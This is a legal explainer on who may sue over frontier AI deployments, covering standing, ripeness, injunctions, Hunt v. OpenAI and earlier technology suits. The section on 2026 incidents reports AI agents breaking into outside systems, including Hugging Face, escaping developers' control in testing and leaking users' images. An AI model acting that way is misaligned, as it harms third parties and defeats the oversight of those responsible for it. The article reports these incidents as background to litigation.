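# Who can sue over frontier AI deployments, and when: regulators, legislators and third parties

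## What a court asks before it hears a suit

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Statutes define the class by the computing power used in training or by the developer's revenue. Deployment means releasing the model to the public, selling access to it, or using it inside the developer's own business or a government. Potential plaintiffs include residents who fear the technology, users and companies that have suffered a loss, regulators, state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of the American states) and members of a legislature. Some would sue earlier, over the testing of a model that the public cannot yet use. Most of the litigation has been in the United States, where the basic rules on who may sue, and when, come from disputes unrelated to AI.

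Before an American judge considers whether a model is safe, the court asks whether the plaintiff has standing (a personal stake that entitles it to sue) and whether the dispute is ripe (developed enough for a court to decide). It also asks whether any law gives this kind of plaintiff a claim, known as a cause of action, and what the court can order if the plaintiff wins. News reports often don't distinguish these questions when a judge throws out a case, but the reason for dismissal affects what the plaintiff can do next. A plaintiff who sued too early can return once the dispute has developed further, whereas one who has no cause of action may need a legislature to create one.

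### A personal stake

The best-known rules on standing are those of the federal courts, which Article III of the US Constitution confines to "Cases" and "Controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must show there:

- Injury in fact: the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a harm that is concrete, that affects the plaintiff personally, and that is actual or imminent rather than conjectural.
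- Traceability: the harm comes from the conduct that the plaintiff complains of, and not from the independent act of someone who is not before the court.
- Redressability: it is likely, and not merely speculative, that a ruling for the plaintiff would remedy the harm.

The plaintiff must prove standing, and the proof required grows as the case goes on. General allegations may be enough in the complaint. If the defendant then asks for judgment without a trial, the plaintiff needs sworn statements or other evidence of specific facts, and at trial those facts have to hold up against the defendant's evidence. A suit over an AI model can therefore survive its first hearing and fail on standing much later.

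*Lujan* concerned the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to consult the Secretary of the Interior about projects that could threaten a listed species. A new rule exempted projects in foreign countries, and wildlife groups sued to restore the requirement. Two of their members swore that projects abroad would harm them. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, Amy Skilbred had visited the habitat of the elephant and the leopard in Sri Lanka, and both intended to go back. When lawyers asked Skilbred when she would return, she said she did not know and that there was a civil war. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that such "some day" intentions did not make an injury imminent. Four justices would also have rejected the suit on redressability, because an order against the Secretary would not have bound the agencies that paid for the projects.

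The act let "any person" sue over a violation, but the majority held that a plaintiff still had to show an injury. A citizen who wants only that the government obey the law shares that interest with everyone else, and Scalia left its protection to Congress and the president. Justices Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, whose votes the majority needed, added the qualification that Congress may define new kinds of injury and new chains of causation if it identifies the injury and ties it to the people who may sue. Kennedy also wrote that the number of people who share a harm does not matter if the plaintiff suffers it in a concrete and personal way. The number of victims would therefore not bar a suit over a disaster that would strike millions, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but a plaintiff would have difficulty proving that the disaster was coming.

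The rules are looser for procedural rights, which are statutory rights to have an official step, such as an assessment, taken before a decision. In Scalia's example, someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam may sue over a missing environmental impact statement, but someone at the other end of the country may not. The neighbor may sue even if the dam is years away and the statement might change nothing.

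Standing is easiest to establish when the government acts directly on the plaintiff. A developer that challenges an AI law will ordinarily have little trouble with standing, because the law binds it. A resident who sues because the government has failed to restrain the developer must also show how the developer would respond to regulation, and the Court in *Lujan* said standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish in that position. Someone defrauded by a criminal who used a model faces a similar problem in suing its developer, who can reply that the injury came from the criminal's independent choice.

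### How near the harm must be

The Supreme Court has used two phrases for how likely a future harm must be before someone can sue over it, "certainly impending" and "substantial risk", and they do not obviously mean the same thing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), people who feared that the government would intercept their international communications asked for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against surveillance under a federal statute. The Court held that they could not sue because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs argued that they were already paying for measures to keep their communications confidential, but the majority said they could not "manufacture standing" by spending money to guard against a hypothetical harm.

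A year later the justices unanimously went the other way in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, had planned a billboard accusing a congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. *Standing*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that the company that owned the space refused the billboard because of an Ohio law against false campaign statements. The group brought a pre-enforcement suit, in which a party challenges a law before anyone has enforced it against that party. It described specific statements it meant to make in later elections and could point to a complaint under the same law in a recent one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a future injury may suffice if it is certainly impending or there is a "substantial risk" of it.

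Lawyers have since argued over how "certainly impending" and "substantial risk" fit together. In SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014), Marty Lederman reasoned that if either showing is enough, a plaintiff only has to show a substantial risk, because any harm that is certainly impending also carries one. Lederman also pointed to older cases in which the Court had required no more than that. The argument is persuasive on the wording, but the facts of the 2014 case favored the plaintiff. Ohio had a record of using its law, which made future enforcement fairly easy to predict. A new AI model has no such record, and a judge who doubts a prediction about it can still rely on *Clapper*.

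The size of the feared harm may matter too. In *Standing Uncertainty*, Andrew Sand proposed that courts judge fear of future harm by its expected value, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. On that measure, a one per cent chance of losing a million dollars counts the same as a certain loss of ten thousand. This would help people who sue over improbable but very grave dangers, as opponents of frontier AI often do. Sand found support for a substantial-risk standard in a footnote to *Clapper*, but the expected-value reading is his own. He called the Court's approach to such fears unclear and inconsistent.

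Ripeness overlaps with standing, since both doctrines keep out disputes about things that may never happen, but it concerns the state of the dispute rather than the plaintiff. A federal court weighs whether the issues are fit for decision now and what hardship the parties would suffer if it waited. Issues are more likely to be fit when they depend on law than on facts still to emerge. The billboard case was easily ripe because the question was legal and delay would have left the group to choose between staying silent and risking proceedings. A court dismisses an unripe suit as too early, and the plaintiff may file again when the facts have developed.

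### A legal claim and a real harm

A plaintiff in federal court needs both standing and a cause of action, which are separate requirements. The Supreme Court drew this distinction most sharply in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold reports with an alert when a consumer's name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names. A dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car, saying he was on a "terrorist list". He sued for himself and 8,184 others under a federal statute that lets consumers claim damages for careless reporting. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

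TransUnion had sent the false alerts to outside businesses for only 1,853 of these people during the period at issue. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it. The Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 had standing on the claim about inaccurate files. Congress had given all 8,185 a cause of action, but the other 6,332 had no concrete harm. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He also gave the example of a factory that pollutes land in Maine in breach of a federal law. The owner of the land can sue, but a resident of Hawaii cannot, even if Congress has given both of them a claim.

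The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion might send out the alerts later. The Court answered that a plaintiff has to show standing for each form of relief it seeks. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask for an injunction, because the order can still prevent the harm. Damages compensate for harm that has occurred, so a person can sue for them if the danger comes true but not if it passes. In Kavanaugh's example, a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely has no claim for damages, even though she was in danger.

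The Court acknowledged in a footnote that knowing of a risk might itself cause present emotional harm, but it took no position on whether that harm would be enough for standing. The 6,332 class members could not raise the question because they had not shown that they even knew of the alerts. A person who says that fear of an AI model has made them ill might make that argument, although the Court in *Clapper* was unsympathetic to plaintiffs who relied on their own reaction to a danger.

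The dissenters thought the majority had taken away a power Congress had always had. Thomas, writing for all four, argued that people may sue over a violation of their own statutory rights without proving further damage, and that they must prove more only when they sue over duties owed to the whole community. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Someone who sues over a finished model that a company plans to sell could similarly ask why the sale is speculative.

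### Stopping a release before trial

Litigation can take years, so a plaintiff who wants to stop a release will usually ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the plaintiff must establish four things:

- it is likely to win the case in the end;
- without the order it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which a later payment could not make good;
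- the balance of hardship between the two sides tips its way;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

*Winter* arose from naval exercises off southern California. Conservation groups said that the Navy's sonar injured whales and dolphins, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement. Lower courts imposed several restrictions, including an order to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship. They had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the harm must be likely. The Court lifted the contested restrictions without deciding whether the animals would suffer or whether the Navy had broken the law. It held that, even if both were true, the need to train crews against quiet submarines plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interest in studying and watching the animals. Justice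 Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, would have let a very strong legal claim make up for less certain harm.

Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not a new kind of activity with completely unknown effects. Lawyers challenging a frontier model can argue that its deployment is such an activity. But he was discussing a statute that requires federal agencies to study the effects of their actions, and a private developer has no such duty unless another law imposes one. The Court also gave great weight to the judgment of military officers, which would count against anyone trying to stop the armed forces from using a model. It noted that judges have milder remedies than halting an activity, such as declaring what the law requires or ordering the missing assessment while the activity continues.

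### Governments and state courts

A government enforcing its own law is in a different position from a private plaintiff. In *Lujan* and *TransUnion*, the Court denied uninjured private plaintiffs a role that it assigned to public officials. Kavanaugh wrote that the executive should choose which lawbreakers to pursue, and how hard, because private plaintiffs do not answer to the people. When an attorney general sues for a civil penalty, a sum paid to the state for breaking a law regardless of who was harmed, the state is protecting its own interest in having its laws obeyed. The attorney general need not produce an injured resident, just as a prosecutor need not show that the state lost something when one person robbed another. Neither case had a government as plaintiff, so the point about injury follows from the Court's reasoning and from long practice rather than from its rulings there.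 Officials still need a law that gives them the claim, and they must still prove the violation. Different rules apply when a state sues to protect its residents' general wellbeing rather than to enforce its own statute, a power called *parens patriae*.

State courts may also be more open than federal ones, because Article III does not bind them, even when they decide questions of federal law. Thomas suggested in the last footnote of his *TransUnion* dissent that the company might gain little from its victory, because consumers whom federal courts turned away could take the same claims to state courts. California's constitution has no equivalent of the "Cases" and "Controversies" clause, so the state's own statutes and judges largely settle who may sue. The state's unfair competition law, which covers almost any unlawful business practice, still allows a private suit only by someone who has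 lost money or property, though the attorney general can sue without such a loss. In ordinary damages suits, California judges also look for a real interest in the outcome.

Even if a plaintiff sues in state court, the defendant can often move the case to federal court, for instance when the claim rests on federal law. If the plaintiff turns out to lack federal standing, the federal judge should send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

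### One release, four plaintiffs

A hypothetical example shows that the questions can have different answers. A company in California announces that in thirty days it will sell access to a new model that can operate a computer by itself. In the company's own tests, the model sometimes moved money without permission. A hypothetical state statute requires developers to publish a safety assessment before release, sets civil penalties, and allows only the attorney general to enforce it. The company releases the model on schedule without publishing an assessment. A federal department starts using it the same week.

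A worried citizen who does not plan to use the model reads about the tests and sues in federal court before the release. Any resident could share her fear, and under *Clapper* she cannot gain standing by spending money on precautions. Her case would be stronger if she could show that her own bank was about to run the model on her account, since that might amount to a substantial risk of harm. The fixed release date helps with ripeness, although nobody yet knows how the model will behave with customers. The statute gives her no private right of action, which would let a private person sue over a violation. She could claim public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, but a private person usually has to show some special harm. Only an injunction would help her, and to get one before trial she must prove that she is likely to be harmed. In *Hunt v. OpenAI*, a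 real suit of this kind, a resident sued to stop the chatbot ChatGPT.

A shopkeeper whose account the model empties a week after release has a clear injury, lost money, and his dispute is ripe. The company may argue that the loss isn't traceable to it, blaming his settings or a thief who hijacked the model. He cannot sue under the safety statute, but he may have a claim for damages in negligence, product liability or contract. If he also wants the model withdrawn, he must separately show standing to seek that order. One past loss does not prove that he will suffer another, especially if he has closed his account.

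The attorney general can sue in a California court on the day of release, because the violation is complete then, even if the model has not yet caused anyone a financial loss. She can ask for the civil penalty, but whether she can also have the model withdrawn depends on the powers the statute gives her and the court. Any penalty goes to the state, so the shopkeeper must bring his own suit to recover his loss. If the attorney general had sued before the release, the company could have replied that it still had time to publish.

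The US senator objects that Congress never authorised the department to use the model. The department is already using it, so the dispute is not premature, but she would struggle to establish standing. Any citizen could complain that officials acted without legal authority, and under *Lujan* that complaint does not give her standing in federal court. She would have to rely on legislative standing, which lets lawmakers sue over harm to their official powers, but federal courts have been slow to grant it to a single member. She would also need a cause of action, which the state safety statute does not give her. Even if she won completely, the ruling would bind only the department, and the company could keep selling the model to everyone else.

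## A resident sues to stop ChatGPT: Hunt v. OpenAI

On 6 May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who lives in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in the federal court in Honolulu. He asked the court to keep OpenAI's products and services out of Hawaii until the company could show that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. He did not say that ChatGPT had harmed him. In September 2025 the court dismissed the suit for lack of standing, without deciding whether the products were safe.

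### Hunt's case

Hunt gave his reasons for suing in a Scientific American opinion article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. For two years he had worked with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to apply the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act before a harm appears because it may be too late afterwards. The bills died soon after they were introduced. Congress had passed no AI safety law, and Hunt wrote that the Trump administration had rolled back nearly all federal regulation of AI. He saw no safeguards for Hawaii at any level of government.

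Much of Hunt's evidence came from OpenAI itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hunt said the company had retreated from its promise to give 20 per cent of its computing resources to "superalignment", its research program on controlling very capable AI. He also cited the departure of senior safety researchers and a decision in April 2025 to drop guardrails against misinformation.

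Hunt described the order he wanted as a pause, which would end once OpenAI restored the 20 per cent commitment, followed the safety framework in its own essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond" and reformed its governance. OpenAI would also need safeguards against political manipulation and protocols to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources. Relying on the company's own promises was sensible, because a judge could hold OpenAI to them without inventing a safety standard. Some conditions would still have been hard to enforce, since a court can check a spending commitment but would struggle to decide when a company's governance was good enough.

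Hunt made five claims under Hawaii law:

- public nuisance, because OpenAI was deploying ever more capable systems without adequate safeguards;
- breach of the public trust doctrine, which obliges the state to conserve Hawaii's natural resources;
- defective design, because the products were less safe than ordinary consumers would expect;
- failure to warn of known risks, including misinformation and deceptive behavior by the models;
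- negligent design, because the company had put commercial interests ahead of safety.

Hunt could bring these claims in federal court because federal courts can hear state-law disputes between citizens of different states. Three of the five claims come from product liability law, which mostly serves people a product has already hurt, but Hunt was trying to use it before an injury occurred.

With his first complaint, Hunt also asked for a preliminary injunction and a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until the court can hear both sides. He replaced the complaint two weeks later, which cancelled those requests, and he did not file them again that summer. The court therefore ruled only on OpenAI's motion to dismiss and never applied the *Winter* test for stopping a product before trial.

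### Why the court dismissed the suit

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled on *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* on 17 September 2025. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, and the court noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries some risks. The court therefore did not find that Hunt's fears were unfounded.

The court first considered the harms Hunt alleged. He had claimed that professional jobs "could" face disruption, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and had "the potential" to deepen inequality. The court italicised these hedging words when it quoted him. Citing *Clapper*, it held that the harms were not "certainly impending" because each depended on a long chain of possibilities. It also found them too general to be concrete.

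The court did not mention the alternative "substantial risk" test from *Susan B. Anthony List*. Hunt had a fair argument under that test, since OpenAI's own leaders had warned of the danger. But that argument would have helped him only on how likely the harm was, and the court had other objections.

One of these was that Hunt had described risks to Hawaii's economy, culture and welfare without showing how they would affect him differently from other residents. Although he was a lawyer and law instructor and had alleged that AI threatened professional jobs in the state, the court found no allegation connecting the general threat to his own life.

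Hunt relied instead on his specialised knowledge of AI safety and his years of advocacy. In response, the court cited two precedents. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Sierra Club, an environmental group, tried to stop a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Supreme Court held that long-standing concern with a subject, and expertise in it, did not entitle the group to sue on the public's behalf. The group had not said that its members used the valley, and it later amended its complaint to say so. In *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), a federal appeals court told a man suing the Secretary of Defense that his "computer expertise" was irrelevant and that he needed a personal stake.

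Hunt replied that the Hawaii Supreme Court had accepted technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue as grounds for standing. The federal court said that a plaintiff in federal court must meet the stricter federal test, without rejecting his reading of Hawaii law. He may therefore have lost his best argument by suing in federal court. If he had sued in a Hawaii court, OpenAI could probably have moved the case to federal court because it is an out-of-state company, but the federal court should then have sent it back because he lacked federal standing.

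Finally, Hunt had to show that a court order would redress the alleged injury. OpenAI argued that an order against it alone would leave other companies free to offer similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt pointed to OpenAI's "overwhelming market position" and to *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 climate case in which the Supreme Court let a state sue even though the remedy might do little to slow global warming. The district court distinguished that case because Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right, and Hunt had none.

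Hunt's point about market position deserved more attention, since removing the largest supplier might reduce a risk even if it could not end it. But he would have needed facts to support it, including some reason to think that people cut off from ChatGPT would not switch to a competitor. The breadth of the harm he described was also a problem. An order against OpenAI would address a plaintiff's fear that its model will misuse her medical records, whatever its rivals do, but it could do much less about a general loss of jobs to AI.

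The court allowed Hunt to rewrite four of his claims by 8 October, but he could not add new defendants or claims without permission. It warned that if he failed to show standing again, the dismissal might be final. Because he was a lawyer, it gave him none of the leniency that judges usually show people who represent themselves.

The federal court rejected the public trust claim for good, ruling that the doctrine binds the state and its agencies, and that OpenAI is a private company. Hunt had said that government bodies across Hawaii used OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them. He had relied heavily on the public trust claim, and in a July brief he argued that the state's courts had already built the legal framework for preventing "irreversible technological harm". He cited the 2024 Nāwahine settlement, which ended a suit by young people against the state over emissions from transport.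 The legal news service MLex covered the brief in *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025).

### Whether the dispute belonged in court at all

OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, an argument that would have mattered even if Hunt had shown an injury. Under this doctrine, federal courts leave some disputes to the elected branches, either because the Constitution assigns the decision to them or because judges have no legal standard for making it. OpenAI told the court that Hunt's complaints were policy issues, which a judge could resolve only by "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", as MLex reported in *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

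Hunt answered that states were free to regulate AI because the Senate had removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill that summer. According to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company replied that this argument "lacks merit" because the doctrine bars claims that rest on policy choices and value judgments. The Senate's decision does show that Congress had not overridden state law, but it is much less relevant to whether a judge should set safety conditions for an AI company when no legislature has done so.

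Hunt gave a different reply in his article, writing that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to the current president and Congress, who had done nothing to regulate AI. That is an understandable reason to sue, but it tends to support OpenAI's description of the case as a political dispute.

A better answer to OpenAI's argument is that judges and juries routinely weigh costs against benefits to decide whether a product is defective or a warning inadequate, and Hunt's design and warning claims raised the same kind of question. The argument was stronger against the order he wanted, because a judge who kept ChatGPT out of an entire state until OpenAI had reformed itself would be acting much like a licensing agency.

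The district court did not decide the matter, saying in a footnote that it had already dismissed the case for lack of standing and that a new complaint might make the argument irrelevant. It also did not decide whether public nuisance can cover harm that has not yet happened. OpenAI had argued that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract" harm that may come from the use of a lawful product. Later plaintiffs will face both arguments.

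### The second attempt

Hunt filed an amended complaint in October 2025 and asked again for an order stopping the use of AI in Hawaii. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025), in the legal newsletter Mealey's, reported that the judge told OpenAI on 9 October to respond. OpenAI did so within a week. According to Mealey's summary in *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), the company argued that possible future harms to Hawaii still did not count as an injury, and that keeping OpenAI out of the state would not prevent them. No report of a ruling on the new complaint has surfaced since, and the status of the case in late 2026 is unclear.

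### What a tool could do and what it did

The Hawaii court found support in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal court in northern California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. That court accepted that the technology might "give rise to grave concerns for society", but said the complaint contained policy grievances unsuited to a federal court and told the plaintiffs that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'* quotes Microsoft mocking the length of a class action that was probably this one. Thirteen plaintiffs had brought that suit against Microsoft and OpenAI over data privacy. A claim that a company misused someone's data can be personal and concrete, but a long argument about the fate of civilization does not strengthen it.

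*Thele v. Google*, which the same California district court decided on 7 July 2026, involved a much narrower complaint. Google originally let users choose whether to turn on Gemini, its AI assistant, in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs said the company later turned it on by default, so that Gemini tracked their private communications without consent. They sued under several privacy and computer-access statutes. Unlike Hunt, they complained about their own accounts, blamed a single company for a specific decision, and had statutes to rely on.

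The court still dismissed their claims. The plaintiffs had listed financial, medical and other information that Gemini "could have" accessed, but had not identified any personal data that it did access or use. They also lacked standing to seek an injunction, because each could remove the risk by switching the feature off.

Vivian Wen and two fellow lawyers, who defend companies against such suits, concluded in a published account of the ruling that a plaintiff must plausibly allege what an AI tool actually did. One trial judge's ruling does not bind others, but the Hawaii court had reasoned in much the same way. The requirement can be hard on users, who can't easily see what an AI system has read. The company may have records that show it, but a dismissal at this stage comes before the plaintiff can demand them.

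A Gmail user can disable Gemini, but a resident like Hunt can't disable the effects of other people's use of ChatGPT, such as a flood of false political messages. A bystander therefore has a greater need for an injunction than a user does, but also has more trouble showing a personal injury.

### What the incidents of 2026 would change

In 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. If Hunt sued now, he could describe events that have already happened.

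This would partly answer the objection that his fears were speculative. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These reports are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but such a record makes another incident easier to predict. Ohio's history of enforcing its election law similarly helped the plaintiffs in *Susan B. Anthony List* show that their fears weren't speculative. The incidents would do little to support Hunt's other predictions, since a break-in at a software platform is not evidence about jobs, tourism or the Hawaiian language.

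They would not give Hunt a personal stake either. Hugging Face could point to an injury of its own, as could a ChatGPT user whose pictures the agents had exposed. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* quotes an allegation by Florida's attorney general that agents leaked users' images and posted them online. A Hawaii resident whose images were leaked this way could probably show injury and traceability, and could claim damages if some law provided for them. An injunction would require a real threat of another leak. Without a loss or a specific threat of his own, Hunt's expertise as a member of the public would help him no more than it did in 2025.

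The order Hunt requested is also poorly suited to preventing the incidents. Keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from experimental models in a test. A plaintiff who relies on that attack needs an order that covers testing, wherever the company does it.

Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Their disclosures strengthen the general case for concern, but they also make redress harder to show in a suit against one developer, because the danger comes from all of them. An OpenAI spokesman has already complained that California singled the company out over a problem every major lab has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A company whose own systems the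 agents had entered would not face this difficulty, because it could ask for an order that kept OpenAI's agents out.

The incidents might help most against the political-question argument, because courts have law for deciding whether a company's agents entered a computer without permission. How much safety research a developer must do before releasing its next model is still much closer to a policy question. The incidents would not help the failed public trust claim, since OpenAI would still be a private company.

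In *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, an article for the legal news service Law360, Kang (2026) examined whether anyone can sue before an AI disaster happens, now that AI executives themselves describe their technology as a possible existential threat. Lawyers remained cautious about such suits, and the headline gave their answer as "Not So Fast".

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups filed a suit that avoids several of Hunt's problems. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models, as Common Dreams reported in *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. Article III does not apply in state court, and suing five developers together makes it harder for any one of them to defend itself by pointing to the others. The order would still not cover foreign developers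 or models already available for download. The complaint relies on past incidents as well as predictions. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed it, says the companies are creating a public nuisance by knowingly developing systems that pose a catastrophic risk.

The groups still have to show that they are entitled to sue. They also rely on California's unfair competition law, according to their statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, so they must show a loss of money or property. Another nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September and tried to meet this requirement by citing the staff time and resources it spent on the incident. In federal court, *Clapper* would be an obstacle to that argument.

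The four groups also want a far broader order than Hunt sought. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, it would bar further work on AI built to improve itself without human oversight. The companies therefore have even more reason than OpenAI had in Hawaii to argue that the decision belongs to a legislature.

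## Earlier suits to stop a new technology: modified bacteria and the Large Hadron Collider

Before Tamlyn Hunt sued, others had asked American courts to stop a new technology that had not yet hurt anyone. In 1984 campaigners persuaded a federal judge to keep genetically modified bacteria off a potato field in California. In 2008 two men sued in the federal court in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might destroy the Earth. The court dismissed their case, as it later dismissed Hunt's. The 1984 and 2008 suits relied on the same environmental statute, and the campaigners' success in 1984 was not due to better evidence of danger.

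### The potato field

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. An agency that is unsure whether it needs one can first write a shorter environmental assessment. Once an agency has properly studied a danger, it may accept the risk, because NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. The act contains no cause of action, so plaintiffs sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful decisions by federal agencies.

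The agency in the bacteria case was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and had written the federal guidelines on gene-splicing at scientists' request. Pendorf (1985) recounts in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms* that the Stanford researcher Paul Berg postponed one of his experiments after a colleague warned that tumor-causing DNA might escape the laboratory and survive in human gut bacteria. Berg then led a group that publicly asked other scientists to defer the most dangerous work, and NIH published its guidelines in 1976.

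Until the 1980s this research was done indoors. Then scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to put altered bacteria on a row of potatoes in northern California to help the plants tolerate frost. Frost cost American farmers $1 billion to $3 billion a year, according to Pendorf. NIH approved the test, which would have been the first deliberate release of a genetically engineered organism into the open environment.

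The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued in September 1983 with other environmental groups and several individuals. They had to show that NIH had skipped a step, not that the bacteria were dangerous, and all the parties agreed that NIH had approved the test without an environmental impact statement or assessment. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that the court had no competence to judge the science. He granted a preliminary injunction on 16 May, nine days before the test was due to begin.

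In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction against the Berkeley test. Judge Skelly Wright pointed out that Congress had named new technology as one of its concerns when it passed NEPA. He also quoted a congressional report that described releases of this kind as a "low probability, high consequence risk". The court did not estimate the probability, because the plaintiffs claimed that NIH had failed to study it. NEPA imposes duties only on federal agencies, but the injunction also covered the university because its scientists needed NIH's approval.

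### How far the injunction reached

Sirica had also barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release. The D.C. Circuit lifted that part of the order as too broad but warned that an injunction would be proper if NIH neglected its duty again. The campaigners had stopped one experiment but would have to challenge any others separately.

The Foundation on Economic Trends asked for an order to stop NIH from approving releases by private firms. A federal judge refused, ruling that NIH could review companies' proposals but did not have to, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a permit for a company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, to test its own modified bacteria outdoors. The campaigners sued again, and this time they lost outright. The judge held that the permit complied with the federal pesticide statute, according to *Foundation on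 Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a summary by the legal reporting service ELR.

Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed its bacteria on strawberry plants in April 1987, and the Berkeley scientists carried out their potato test a few days later. The 1984 injunction had contributed to a delay of almost three years but had not prevented the release. That outcome could satisfy people who wanted a proper study before the experiment, but not a plaintiff who wanted to stop it altogether. Florida's agriculture commissioner, Doyle Conner, whose state had lost $1.1 billion to a single freeze in 1983, called the opponents "Luddites".

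The Supreme Court later made such injunctions harder to get. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), farmers who grew conventional alfalfa sued after the Department of Agriculture lifted its controls on alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller. The department had not prepared an environmental impact statement. The Court agreed that the farmers had standing, because pollen from the new crop could reach their fields and they would have to pay for testing and other precautions. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, they were guarding against a danger that the trial judge had found to be real.

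The justices nevertheless threw out a nationwide ban on planting, holding that a missing impact statement does not automatically justify an injunction and that a plaintiff must satisfy the ordinary test for one. The trial judge had already cancelled the department's decision, which again made the crop illegal to plant, so the Court saw no need for an injunction as well. A plaintiff who challenges an agency's approval may therefore need only to have it cancelled.

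### The end of the world in federal court

Luis Sancho, a Spanish citizen living in Hawaii, and Walter Wagner, a Hawaii resident, filed their suit in March 2008. They described three ways the collider could destroy the planet. It might make a "strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would convert the rest of the Earth into the same substance. It might make a microscopic black hole that the Earth would fall into, or a magnetic monopole (a particle with only one magnetic pole) that would set off a runaway reaction. A safety review by CERN, the European organization that owns the collider, had found no basis for any of these fears.

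Sancho and Wagner named CERN as a defendant, along with the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, a federal physics laboratory. They relied on NEPA and on European policy documents about precaution. Judge Helen Gillmor rejected the European documents at the hearing because they were not part of American law.

The government argued that the two men lacked standing, but Gillmor never reached the question. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), she dismissed the case because the American role in the collider was not a "major Federal action" and NEPA therefore did not apply. She looked at two things:

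- Money. The United States had paid $531 million of a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9 per cent. Courts had previously found 10 per cent too little. Money budgeted for future years did not count, because the government had not yet committed it irrevocably.
- Control. American agencies had helped with 38 of about 1,890 magnets and with two of the four detectors. On CERN's governing council, the United States was an observer without a vote.

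Gillmor added that Congress did not pass NEPA to let scientists argue about the collider in federal court. She ruled on 26 September 2008, sixteen days after CERN sent the first beams around the ring.

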